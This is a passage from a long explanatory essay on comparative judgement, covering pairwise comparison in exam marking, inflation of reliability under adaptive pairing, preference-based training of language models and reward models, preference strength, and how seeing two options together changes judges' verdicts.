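The advice is sensible because the usual coefficient can miss disagreement between people. In one unpublished study with nine novice judges, scale separation reliability was 0.76 but split-halves reliability was only 0.26. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma also warn, in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, that the coefficient may be too high when judges differ in the underlying model they judge by. More comparisons don't always produce high reliability. Kinnear and colleagues found three datasets, on cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza, where people have different tastes and reliability was below 0.8 even though each item appeared more than 100 times.

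### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Comparisons between scripts of similar quality are more informative, so Pollitt recommended adaptive pairing, in which software uses the results so far to match such scripts. He reported a trial with 54 judges and 1,000 pieces of primary-school writing, in which reliability reached 0.96 after each piece had appeared about 16 times. Verhavert and colleagues considered at least 26 appearances necessary to reach 0.90 without adaptive pairing.

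*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliabilities above 0.8 even from random verdicts, so such figures can be misleading. Tom Bramley worked for the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, and Chris Wheadon for No More Marking, a company that runs comparison software.

An extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose that judges compare 100 equally good essays in pairs and decide each comparison by tossing a coin. In the first round, 50 essays win and 50 lose. After that, the software pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers. Because no winner meets a loser again, the only evidence about the gap between the groups is the 50 first-round verdicts, all of which the winners won. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore put the two groups infinitely far apart. With random pairing,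 about half of a winner's later opponents would be first-round losers and would beat it half the time, which would bring the groups' scores back together.

Real software mixes the groups more, so the gap stays finite. If the gap were 4 units, the scores would have a standard deviation of at least 2. Twenty close contests per essay would give a standard error of about 0.45, and the reliability would be (4 − 0.2) ÷ 4, or 0.95, even though the verdicts contain no information. The formula for the standard error includes the number of close contests per essay but doesn't account for how little evidence connects the two groups. Poorly connected layouts had the same weakness in the previous section, except that here chance also decides which essays end up in which group.

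Bramley and Sylvia Vitello then measured the inflation with real examiners and 150 GCSE English essays. One team judged pairs that the software chose adaptively, and another judged random pairs. The coefficient was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 with random pairing. Judges also compared every essay in a subset with every other, which let Bramley and Vitello estimate how much the adaptive scale had stretched and correct its coefficient to 0.84. But the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with other measures of the students' ability, so the higher adaptive coefficient did not indicate better measurement.

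Kinnear and colleagues found the same pattern across studies. Scale separation reliability averaged 0.92 in the 19 adaptive datasets, compared with 0.85 in 32 non-adaptive ones with a similar number of appearances per item.

Pollitt defended the method with simulations that used a realistic spread of quality taken from earlier adaptive studies. Bramley and Vitello called this circular, since adaptive pairing might have inflated the spread in those studies too. Richard Kimbell, who led early trials of the method in design and technology, however, accepts in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (2022) that careful investigation had found a problem in the adaptive part of the algorithm. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* credits Bramley's criticism with making the company's adaptive software stronger and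 assures customers that its results are now reliable, though the company has a commercial interest in saying so. Many researchers have changed their practice more drastically. Jones and Davies advise pairing scripts at random and, where possible, also reporting split-halves reliability.

### Comparing, or marking many times

Even an accurate reliability coefficient doesn't show that comparing is better than marking, because a script in a comparison study is usually read 20 or more times, by several judges, while an ordinary exam script is read once or twice. Benton and Gallacher investigated how much of the reliability comes from these extra readings. They used the 150 essays from Bramley and Vitello's experiment, which 17 examiners had also marked in an earlier study. Holmes and colleagues summarise the results.

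The criterion was how well each set of scores predicted the students' results on related tests. Scores from random comparisons predicted them better than a single examiner's marks, about as well as the marks of two examiners, and less well than the marks of all 17. But the comparisons took 23.5 minutes per essay, while marking each essay twice took 14 minutes.

Benton and Gallacher then simulated a comparison study from the marks alone. For each pair that a judge had compared, they took one examiner's marks for the two essays and declared the essay with more marks the winner. They fitted the same model to these artificial choices. The resulting scores predicted the students' other results at least as well as the scores from real choices did, so looking at two essays together had apparently added nothing. Much of the advantage over single marking came from pooling many people's verdicts, and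 a smaller part came from the statistical model, which removes differences in leniency between examiners.

The crowd workers in the experiment by Shah and colleagues did better when they chose directly than when the researchers derived choices from their scores. Their results may differ from those of examiners because examiners have training and a mark scheme, whereas a worker estimating the distance between two cities may have no usable standard. If so, comparison helps most where people lack a standard for scoring.

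Examiners may also be marking when they are supposed to be comparing. Kelly and colleagues note that Thurstone worked with things people could judge almost at a glance, such as handwriting samples. A judge comparing two essays, however, has to remember the first while reading the second. Bramley suspected that judges might fall back on an internal standard, which comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. Leech and Chambers (2022) studied this process at Cambridge in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?* Some judges said they could compare scripts only by marking them in the traditional way, although their instructions ruled this out.

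The Ofqual study offers another way to separate the effect of the question's format from that of the number of readings, because one person's ranking can be compared directly with one person's marks. Besides the ordinary marking, 12 to 15 examiners per question each ranked 60 answers by quality, using six or seven sample answers as fixed points. The correlation with the chief examiner's order averaged 0.59 for ranking and 0.57 for marking, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, many of the examiners who ranked were new to the exam paper, which may have put ranking at a disadvantage.

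The same examiners also compared pairs of answers online. They made 892 comparisons for each of two questions, about 13.5 per answer, and scale separation reliability was 0.88 and 0.87. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the marks of six or seven examiners whose orders correlate at 0.53 would also give a reliability of about 0.88. If, as Benton and Gallacher estimated, a comparison takes half as long as marking a script, 13.5 comparisons take about as long as marking an answer seven times. This suggests that the two methods achieve the same reliability for the same work, but the calculation is rough because it mixes two kinds of coefficient and borrows its timings from another exam.

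### What the judges reward

Pollitt suggested that there is no better evidence of validity than many judges agreeing that one piece of work is more creative than another. Kelly and colleagues call this the "intrinsic validity" argument and object that judges can agree for the wrong reasons. Without a mark scheme, the judges' choices don't show whether they preferred a script for its argument or its neatness.

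McMahon and Jones had teachers and students compare the same chemistry reports. Teachers favoured scientific explanation, while students favoured recall of facts. Both groups produced reliable scales, with coefficients of 0.874 for the teachers and 0.893 for the students, so a researcher who had recruited only students could not have told from the coefficient that teachers would judge the reports differently.

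The usual check on judges doesn't solve the problem. Researchers measure how far each judge's choices depart from the model's predictions, and some remove judges who depart unusually far, known as misfits. If the scores give A a 91% chance of beating B, choosing B counts as surprising, whether the judge was careless or saw a merit in B that others overlooked. Kelly and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to claim validity from the combined views of experts and then discard an expert for holding a different view. Jones and Davies are also sceptical of the statistic, because removing one misfit often produces another.

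Pollitt also took the claim that all judgements are comparisons from Donald Laming, whose theory of tones appeared in the previous section. Kelly and colleagues give the rest of the quotation, in which Laming calls these comparisons "little better than ordinal". Laming thought people are easily swayed when they have no objective basis for comparison, and he recommended exam questions that examiners can mark objectively.

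Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, reply that they never considered the method valid by definition and have spent years testing it. In some of their studies, secondary students' numeracy predicted their scores on open-ended mathematics tasks, but their skill in written communication did not. Among primary-school children both predicted the scores, so judges may have rewarded good writing as well as good mathematics. In another study, expert judges of a mathematics exam said that originality and formal notation had counted for a script, and errors and untidy presentation against it. Untidiness is the kind of surface feature that Kelly and colleagues worry about. Judges' own reports don't show how much it mattered, and examiners who mark rather than compare may be swayed by it too.

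Jones and Inglis also found that people who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 judged mathematical work unreliably, and that their scores agreed only modestly with those of mathematicians. Even when comparing, judges therefore need to know the subject, although they may need little training in the method.

Another way to check what judges reward is to see whether their scores agree with marks. Holmes and colleagues list several results:

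| Work | Correlation with marks |
|---|---|
| Biology, whole exam scripts | 0.91–0.95 |
| Psychology, whole exam scripts | 0.81–0.88 |
| GCSE English essays, against the average of 17 examiners | 0.80 |
| Geography essay | 0.63 |
| English literature, whole exam scripts | 0.54 |

The psychology judges ranked packs of ten scripts, and the researchers derived the pairs from the rankings. The low figures for geography and literature could mean that comparing rewards different qualities from marking, but noisy marks would also lower them. Two measures of the same quality with reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.88 should correlate at no more than √(0.53 × 0.88), or about 0.68. If the geography marks were as unreliable as those in Ofqual's history study, 0.63 would be close to that limit. High agreement doesn't prove validity either, since marks can be flawed. Defenders of comparison argue that a mark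 scheme can reproduce the wording of an idea such as "conceptual understanding" but misses its meaning.

A student who loses a university place needs a reason as well as an accurate score. With a mark scheme, an examiner can show which points the essay lacked. Pollitt answers that the record of comparisons serves as an audit trail and that a disputed script can go back for more comparisons. Kelly and colleagues respond that extra comparisons don't show that judges used appropriate criteria. Jones and Davies note that many websites let judges write a comment with each choice, which would give the student some explanation but use some of the time that comparing is meant to save.

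Comparisons alone also do not show whether an essay deserves to pass. Some studies solve this by mixing in scripts from earlier years with known grades, or official examples of work on the boundary between two grades. These scripts tie the new scores to an existing standard, as the anchor paintings do in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Research Matters 33* (2022) also reports pilots in which the exam board OCR used comparisons to help set grade boundaries, which does not change how individual scripts are marked.

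Ofqual's examiners tried to apply an explicit standard without awarding points. Before the study, the three chief examiners drew up a one-page diagram for each question, showing what a good answer should do and roughly how important each element was. All the examiners practised with the diagrams for a day. They then chose between whole answers with these criteria in mind, and the resulting order closely matched the order from the mark scheme.

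## Training language models on choices between two answers

AI developers use comparisons to train the model that wrote the answers, whereas examiners compare essays that students have already finished. The developers' judges therefore keep seeing new answers, which should improve as training goes on. Paul Christiano argued for comparisons with this use in mind in *Optimizing with comparisons*, a note on the website Arbital.

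### Why Christiano prefers comparing

Christiano imagines having to give a single action by an AI system a score between 0 and 1. He finds this hard because his opinion of the action depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. A clumsy answer about Accutane might be impressive from a weak model but disappointing from a strong one. If he sees two options, he can compare them with each other.

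Christiano considers spreading the scores over the whole scale, so that any two importantly different answers get clearly different scores. The scores would have to be sensitive, because training can't reward a small improvement that doesn't change the score. They would also have to be consistent. A rater who gives one answer 0.62 and a slightly better one 0.63 must still apply the same standard a thousand answers later, because an error of 0.02 is enough to reverse their order. He thinks these two demands conflict, and that random noise in the scores makes the problem worse.

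Scoring is especially unhelpful early in training, when every output is bad. On a five-point scale, a rater might give nearly all of them a 1, and those scores wouldn't show which were less bad. If the rater instead chooses the better of two bad answers, the model can still be trained toward that one.

Christiano also describes other ways to give the rater something to measure against. A rater with unlimited time could list everything the system might have done. Or a critic could propose a different action, and the rater could lower the score if the critic's proposal was better. He regards comparing two outputs of the same model as a simpler version of using a critic.

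His evidence is his own sense of which task feels easier. The crowd workers in the study by Shah and colleagues fit his account, but the English examiners, who had a mark scheme, gained nothing from choosing directly. His main objection is to scoring an answer in isolation, and a rater who scored two answers side by side would also have an alternative in view.

### Answers that beat each other in a cycle

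If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no answer is best, and it isn't obvious what a model trained on their choices should learn. Christiano's solution is to treat comparison as a zero-sum game. Two players each pick an answer without seeing the other's pick, and the player whose answer the judge prefers gets 1 point from the other. The table shows the points for the player who picks the answer on the left.

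| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| C | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A player who always picks A loses every round to an opponent who picks C. A player who picks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each still loses ½ − ¼ = ¼ of a point per round, on average, to an opponent who always picks C. But if the player picks each answer a third of the time, every opponent averages zero. This mix is the minimax equilibrium, meaning its worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers all finite games of this kind.

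The mix is uneven when some majorities are larger than others. Suppose that 90% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. If the points equal the share of judges in favour minus the share against, the equilibrium is to answer A one time in six, B one time in six and C two times in three. A reward model would score A highest, because A wins 65% of its comparisons on average, C 50% and B 35%. Training against that reward model would push the language model towards always answering A, although 60% of judges prefer C to A.

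Christiano defends the equilibrium because no answer in it is reliably outperformed by another. In the simple cycle, replacing A with C helps against A but hurts against B. He thinks the equilibrium is the only solution that could be sensible if preferences come as comparisons, though he adds that it may still not be. It also lacks a zero point separating good answers from bad ones, so if all three answers were dangerous, the model would still give one of them at random.

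Christiano points out that training doesn't need a separate opponent, because one model can play both sides. Developers draw two outputs from it, ask which is better and adjust the model towards the winner. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved that one player is enough and built a training method on this. Their method, which needs no reward model, draws several outputs from the model, compares them in pairs and rewards each output by the share of comparisons it wins. In simulated control tasks, where a program supplied the preferences, it learned faster than methods with a reward model, and it found the equilibrium when preferences formed a cycle.

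Cycles can arise even if every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of judges rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Swamy and colleagues cite psychology papers from 1954 to 1970 as evidence that cycles occur in practice, but this evidence doesn't show how common cycles are in judgements of AI answers.

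They also worry that when judges are split about evenly between two answers, a tiny error in the reward model could make the language model always give the same one. The minimax solution helps less here than with cycles, because if 51% of judges prefer one answer, the equilibrium is also to always give that answer.

According to *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), researchers who study voting had already analysed the same solution under the name "maximal lotteries", in work going back to 1965. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies it to language models, and *RSPO* (2025) describes the solution as the aim of most methods that train a language model against itself.

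### From robots to language models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained AI systems on human choices in eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. They used a reward model rather than the minimax game. Contractors watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or said they couldn't compare them. Each choice took three to five seconds. While the system practised, contractors judged its newest clips, and their choices kept updating the reward model.

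The reward model gives a number to every moment of a clip, and the numbers add up to a total. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two clips' totals into P, the probability that a person prefers clip 1. Training then reduces the usual penalty for reward models, extended here to cover ties:

loss = −sum over all comparisons of [m₁ × ln P + m₂ × ln(1 − P)]

When the person picks clip 1, m₁ is 1 and m₂ is 0, and the values are reversed when they pick clip 2. A tie sets both to ½, so training moves the totals closer together. The loss from a tie is 0.69 if the totals are equal and 0.84 if they differ by 1.10.

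Christiano and colleagues changed the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however different the clips are, so the predicted probability cannot exceed 95%. Without this change, a single careless click on an obvious pair could produce a very large loss.

About 700 comparisons were enough to train the simulated robots nearly as well as the tasks' true reward did. The contractors' choices were less effective in some of the games, and in Qbert the system never got past the first level. The method also taught behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

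People had to keep comparing answers throughout training. When the researchers used only comparisons collected at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between clips rather than score them, mainly because they found that people chose much more consistently than they scored, but they didn't publish a measurement of the difference. In their one test of the two formats, they used no human scores, and instead trained one reward model on the exact total reward of each clip and another on error-free choices derived from those totals. Choices worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. In the games, where the researchers had limited the rewards to a narrow range, neither format was consistently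 better. The test shows that choices can be easier for a model to learn from, but it didn't measure whether they are easier for people to give.

By 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, were using human rankings to train language models to write summaries. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) credits Ouyang and colleagues (2022) and Bai and colleagues (2022) with introducing such reward models for language models that follow instructions. The formula stayed the same, with whole answers replacing clips.

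The judge's task changed much more, because a contractor can take in a two-second clip at a glance but has to read and understand an answer about Accutane. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes even comparisons as hard to collect for long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics, where a judge who can't follow the content may judge the style instead.

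### Ratings and choices for the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether ratings and choices lead to the same verdicts. They used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers combined the verdicts of three workers in each format and checked whether the higher-rated answer was also the one workers chose.

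| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices agree | 40.6% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats therefore conflicted on about 59% of pairs, though most of these conflicts involved a tie. Chance alone would produce about 33% agreement given these shares of ties and wins, so kappa is only about 0.11.

Bansal and colleagues argue that the conflicts arise because people attend to different qualities when they rate than when they compare. But different people gave the ratings and the choices, so ordinary disagreement between people also contributes. The researchers measured that disagreement by comparing a fourth worker's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. The fourth worker agreed 62.7% of the time. By the same rule, ratings and choices agree about 63%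 of the time (40.6 + 45.0/2). Ratings and choices therefore disagreed about as much as different workers' choices did. The format may still have had some effect, since verdicts combined from three workers should agree better than those of a single worker.

GPT-3.5's ratings conflicted with its choices on 58% of 42,000 pairs, and GPT-4's did on 50% of pairs in a smaller test. Differences between people can't explain these conflicts, but 47% of GPT-3.5's choices were ties, which is another problem. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed or it picked no winner.

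Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers by Alpaca, and crowd workers judged the picks against answers by an older OpenAI model. The choice-trained model had an advantage only when the workers also made choices. In that case, its picks won 45.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the ratings-trained model's picks and 33.9% for Alpaca's ordinary answers. When workers gave ratings instead, the two models improved on the ordinary answers by almost the same amount, 4.3 percentage points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the ratings-trained one.

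For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA researchers had the same people score answers and choose between them. Three to five annotators saw each question with two answers. They first scored both answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

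Scores and choices matched far better than in the earlier study. The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the direction and strength of the choice. Part of the improvement probably comes from annotators remembering the scores they had just given. Choices still added detail, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

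Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. A model's score is roughly the percentage of pairs in which it rates the better answer higher.

| Data used for training | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Choices, direction only | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
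| Scores first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

The weighting multiplies the loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Another method, which required a wider gap between the two numbers for a stronger preference, did no better than using only which answer was preferred. With about 3,000 pairs, chance can easily shift a result by half a point, so training on scores and training on weighted choices worked about equally well. Training on unweighted choices worked slightly worse than either. This counts somewhat against the claim that comparisons are better for training, especially since RewardBench tests only whether a model puts two answers in the right order.

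Scores also have a fixed zero point, which is lost when people only choose between two answers. The model trained on helpfulness scores usually gave numbers between 0 and 4 that kept the meaning of the original scores, so a developer could use it to discard every answer below 2. The best model trained on choices gave numbers from −33.50 to 2.65, which had no fixed meaning.

### Winning two prompts out of three

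Christiano thought training could safely ignore preference strength for most of the uses he had in mind. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that ignoring it can lead to selecting the wrong model. In their example, a developer must choose between two models that differ on three prompts (the questions or instructions users type). The first model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while the second has slightly better style on the other two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the first model is better by 100 to 0.4.

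Some training data record only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only such data can return the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of candidate models.

The theorem assumes a single developer who has a preference between any two models and whose preferences contain no cycles. Small changes in how often a model gives each answer must not cause sudden jumps in preference. If the developer prefers one model to another, mixing both with the same third model must not reverse the preference. Under these assumptions, a model's value is the sum, over all prompts and answers, of each answer's value multiplied by the probability that the model gives it.

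The proof needs only two prompts and two developers. Suppose one developer runs a medical service and the other sells a proofreading tool. They agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their judges produce identical data. But the medical developer cares more about the first prompt, where the careful model gives the better answer, and the proofreading developer cares more about the second, where the polished model does. An algorithm given only this data must return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model.

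The lack of a zero point doesn't affect this argument, because adding the same amount to the value of every answer to a prompt raises both models' scores equally. But the data also lack a common unit across prompts, so a developer can't weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

The theorem also doesn't show how often choices lead to the wrong model. If one of the available models gives the best answer to every prompt, choices alone are enough to find it. The problem arises when improving some answers makes others worse. To show that this happens, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 prompts during an ordinary training run on choices, and the loss on 27 of them was higher than at the start. The theorem wouldn't apply if a developer asked judges to compare whole models, but the judges might need weeks to decide.

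Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often judges choose an answer doesn't reliably show how strongly they prefer it, although the Bradley–Terry model assumes it does. In their example, nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The percentages would be almost the same, even though the difference in medical advice matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one choice per pair, so researchers can't calculate a percentage for each pair.

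### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum measured how strongly labellers preferred one answer to another by borrowing a question from economics. Labellers put the better answer on top and typed the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one, though they didn't actually pay. In a variant, labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement that counted as 1. Five labellers, some of them undergraduates, gave more than 25,000 such judgements.

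Money provides the common unit, since an improvement worth $5 should matter as much as five worth $1 each, whereas a step on a five-point scale has no fixed size. According to a second theorem, training a reward model to predict the dollar amounts for every pair of answers to every prompt leads to the most preferred model. The theorem assumes that the amounts are exact and that a dollar is worth the same however much a person has already spent.

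The amounts that real labellers give for an improvement are unlikely to be exact. In the experiment by Guest and colleagues, students were poor at reporting how many sizes apart two lines were, and judging the importance of an improvement is harder. Christiano and colleagues had avoided scores because people gave them inconsistently, and putting an amount on an improvement also requires a consistent standard across prompts. The labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set. Only one labeller judged each pair in the training data, so individual errors could not be reduced by averaging.

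People also differ in how freely they spend imaginary money, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This puts generous and thrifty labellers on the same scale, but it also removes any real difference in how much they cared. Labellers reported that giving an amount took only about 6–10% longer than choosing between two answers.

The amounts contain some information, since a model trained on them predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. Whitfill and Slocum also take the pattern of the amounts as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because it didn't follow the logistic curve in that model's formula. This argument is weak because the formula describes how choices vary for a single pair, not how the gaps between different pairs are distributed.

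Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment reproduced the three-prompt problem. Labellers gave choices and amounts for three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where training on amounts was right 92% of the time and training on choices 33%. They counted both methods as right when a labeller had no preference between the models. They had piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the experiment may overstate the advantage of amounts.

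In a second experiment, a reward model supplied the preferences in place of people. Training on the exact strength of its preferences led to an average reward 50% higher than training on its choices. This shows how useful preference strength would be if judges could report it without error.

The third experiment used the labellers' real data. Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model with seven billion parameters, once on choices and once on amounts. They used versions of a method that adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the answer that labellers had preferred. The last row gives each model's wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, an automatic test.

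| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts didn't favour the preferred answer more often overall, but it did better on important pairs and worse on style, as the theory predicts. Most of the differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. The results also depended heavily on a setting that controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. At one value, the two models favoured the preferred answer in 50% and 65% of pairs, and at another, both fell below chance, at 34%.

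### Cheaper ways to record strength

Asking whether an answer is "slightly better" or "much better" gives more information than a bare choice but less than a price. With the weights from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the careful model would earn 3 points for avoiding the medical error and the polished model would earn 1 point for each of its two improvements in style, so the careful model would win 3 to 2. But if the polished model had slightly better style on four prompts, it would win 4 to 3, because a three-step scale can't show that one improvement is worth 500 times as much as another.

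People also find it hard to agree on these grades. The annotators' raw verdicts on direction and strength had a kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.878 by dropping outlying verdicts and excluding pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues against forcing graded preferences into a formula designed for two outcomes. Its method learns from the data how large the gap between two reward values must be before people move from "slightly better" to the next grade, so developers don't have to choose weights such as 1, 2 and 3. About 85% of its predictions on new data were within one grade of the human verdict, which is a lenient standard on a scale with few grades.

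Another approach, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, 2025), infers how strongly people prefer one answer from signals such as how quickly they chose and how many annotators agreed, without asking them directly. A quick choice suggests a clear difference, but people also choose quickly when the answers are short. The method therefore uses these signals only to rank comparisons, and only where the signals are likely to be comparable. It needed less data than existing methods in tests that used simulated response times, real annotator agreement on language-model answers, and simulated control tasks.

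Speed and agreement have the same weakness as choice percentages, because they mainly show how easy a difference is to see. An annotator might spot a spelling mistake in a second but take several minutes to notice that an answer about Accutane omits the pregnancy warning.

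## When seeing two answers together changes the verdict

Showing people two options side by side can change which one they prefer, even when the question stays the same. Psychologists call the side-by-side format joint evaluation, and they call it separate evaluation when a person sees only one option. People can give scores in either format, so this distinction differs from the one between scoring and choosing.

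### Two second-hand dictionaries

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students read about both dictionaries and named a price for each, while the rest read about only one. The average prices are on Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning.

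| Dictionary | Seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Chance would produce a reversal this large less than once in a thousand experiments. The $4 gap between the groups who saw a single dictionary is weaker evidence by itself, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Every student named a price, so the reversal comes from what they saw, not from the kind of answer they gave.

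Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a reference point. Most students didn't know whether 10,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary, but they knew a torn cover was bad. Students who saw one dictionary therefore priced it mainly by its cover. Those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries as the other.

In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) tested the idea with a made-up university entrance exam. Each of 294 students saw one applicant's exam score and rated her potential from 0 to 10. Some knew nothing about other applicants' scores, while others knew that the average was 1,250 or that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400.

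| What the student knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The lowest and highest scores | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who knew neither the average nor the range rated the best and worst scores almost alike. Knowing the average helped students tell good scores from bad ones, but only those who knew the range clearly separated all four scores.

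Telling people the range of a feature's values can remove a reversal. Hsee had 202 students price two CD changers, one with clearer sound and one that held more discs. Students who saw only one machine would pay $212 for the clearer one or $256 for the larger one. Those who saw both would pay $228 for the clearer one and $204 for the larger one. Hsee told other students the best and worst sound distortion figures on the market, and they priced the clearer machine higher whether they saw one machine or both. A mark scheme may have given the English examiners similar reference points, which the crowd workers guessing city distances lacked.

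The completeness of an AI answer is probably hard to judge in isolation. A patient who reads only Llama's answer about Accutane has no reason to notice that it omits the physician's warning that the drug can kill the fetus. The omission is easier to spot when the two answers are side by side. Length is also hard to judge alone, because few readers know how long an answer about acne medicine should be. Seeing two answers together could therefore make people give more weight to both substance and padding.

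### Whether joint judgements are better

Joint evaluation sometimes corrects a mistake. Hsee (1998) found that when people saw one dinner set at a time, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When they saw the two sets side by side, they valued the larger one more.

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated that line of experiments and describe the replication as mostly successful. A SIPS conference talk on the same work, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), gives the results for 403 participants. When the options were judged separately, participants favored the lesser one in all three studies the talk lists, with effects of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard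 deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the original experiments. There was weaker support for the finding that people prefer the greater option when they judge both together.

Joint evaluation isn't always the better guide. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment about a dispute with a neighbour. When participants compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they saw one settlement at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. Someone who accepts the $600 then lives with that settlement without the other to compare it with, and may resent the neighbour's $800 more than they enjoy the extra $100.

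Hsee and Zhang argue in *Distinction Bias* (2004) that people who compare options overestimate how much the difference will matter to them later, when they have only one. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of these experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, with mixed results. In one, people who saw several outcomes together, such as selling 80, 160 or 240 books, again expected larger differences in happiness than people who imagined a single outcome. They didn't similarly overestimate the effect of differences in kind rather than amount.

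Chatbot users usually read only one answer. A judge who sees two answers together may pick the one with a slightly warmer tone, even though someone reading either answer alone wouldn't have noticed anything lacking. But a missing pregnancy warning can harm a patient who never notices that it is missing. Joint evaluation is therefore more useful for differences that matter even when the user can't see them.

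### Planting distractions

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features sway choices between answers more than scores. The judges were four language models, two from Meta's Llama series and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. Other models rewrote answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or even correct errors.

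One test used 400 prompts with three formatting rules each, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs. The judges had to assess only whether an answer followed the rules, which a program could check. When the original and the rewritten answer both followed every rule, the judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time. When asked to choose between them, the judges declared a tie only 2–7% of the time, although the instructions allowed ties.

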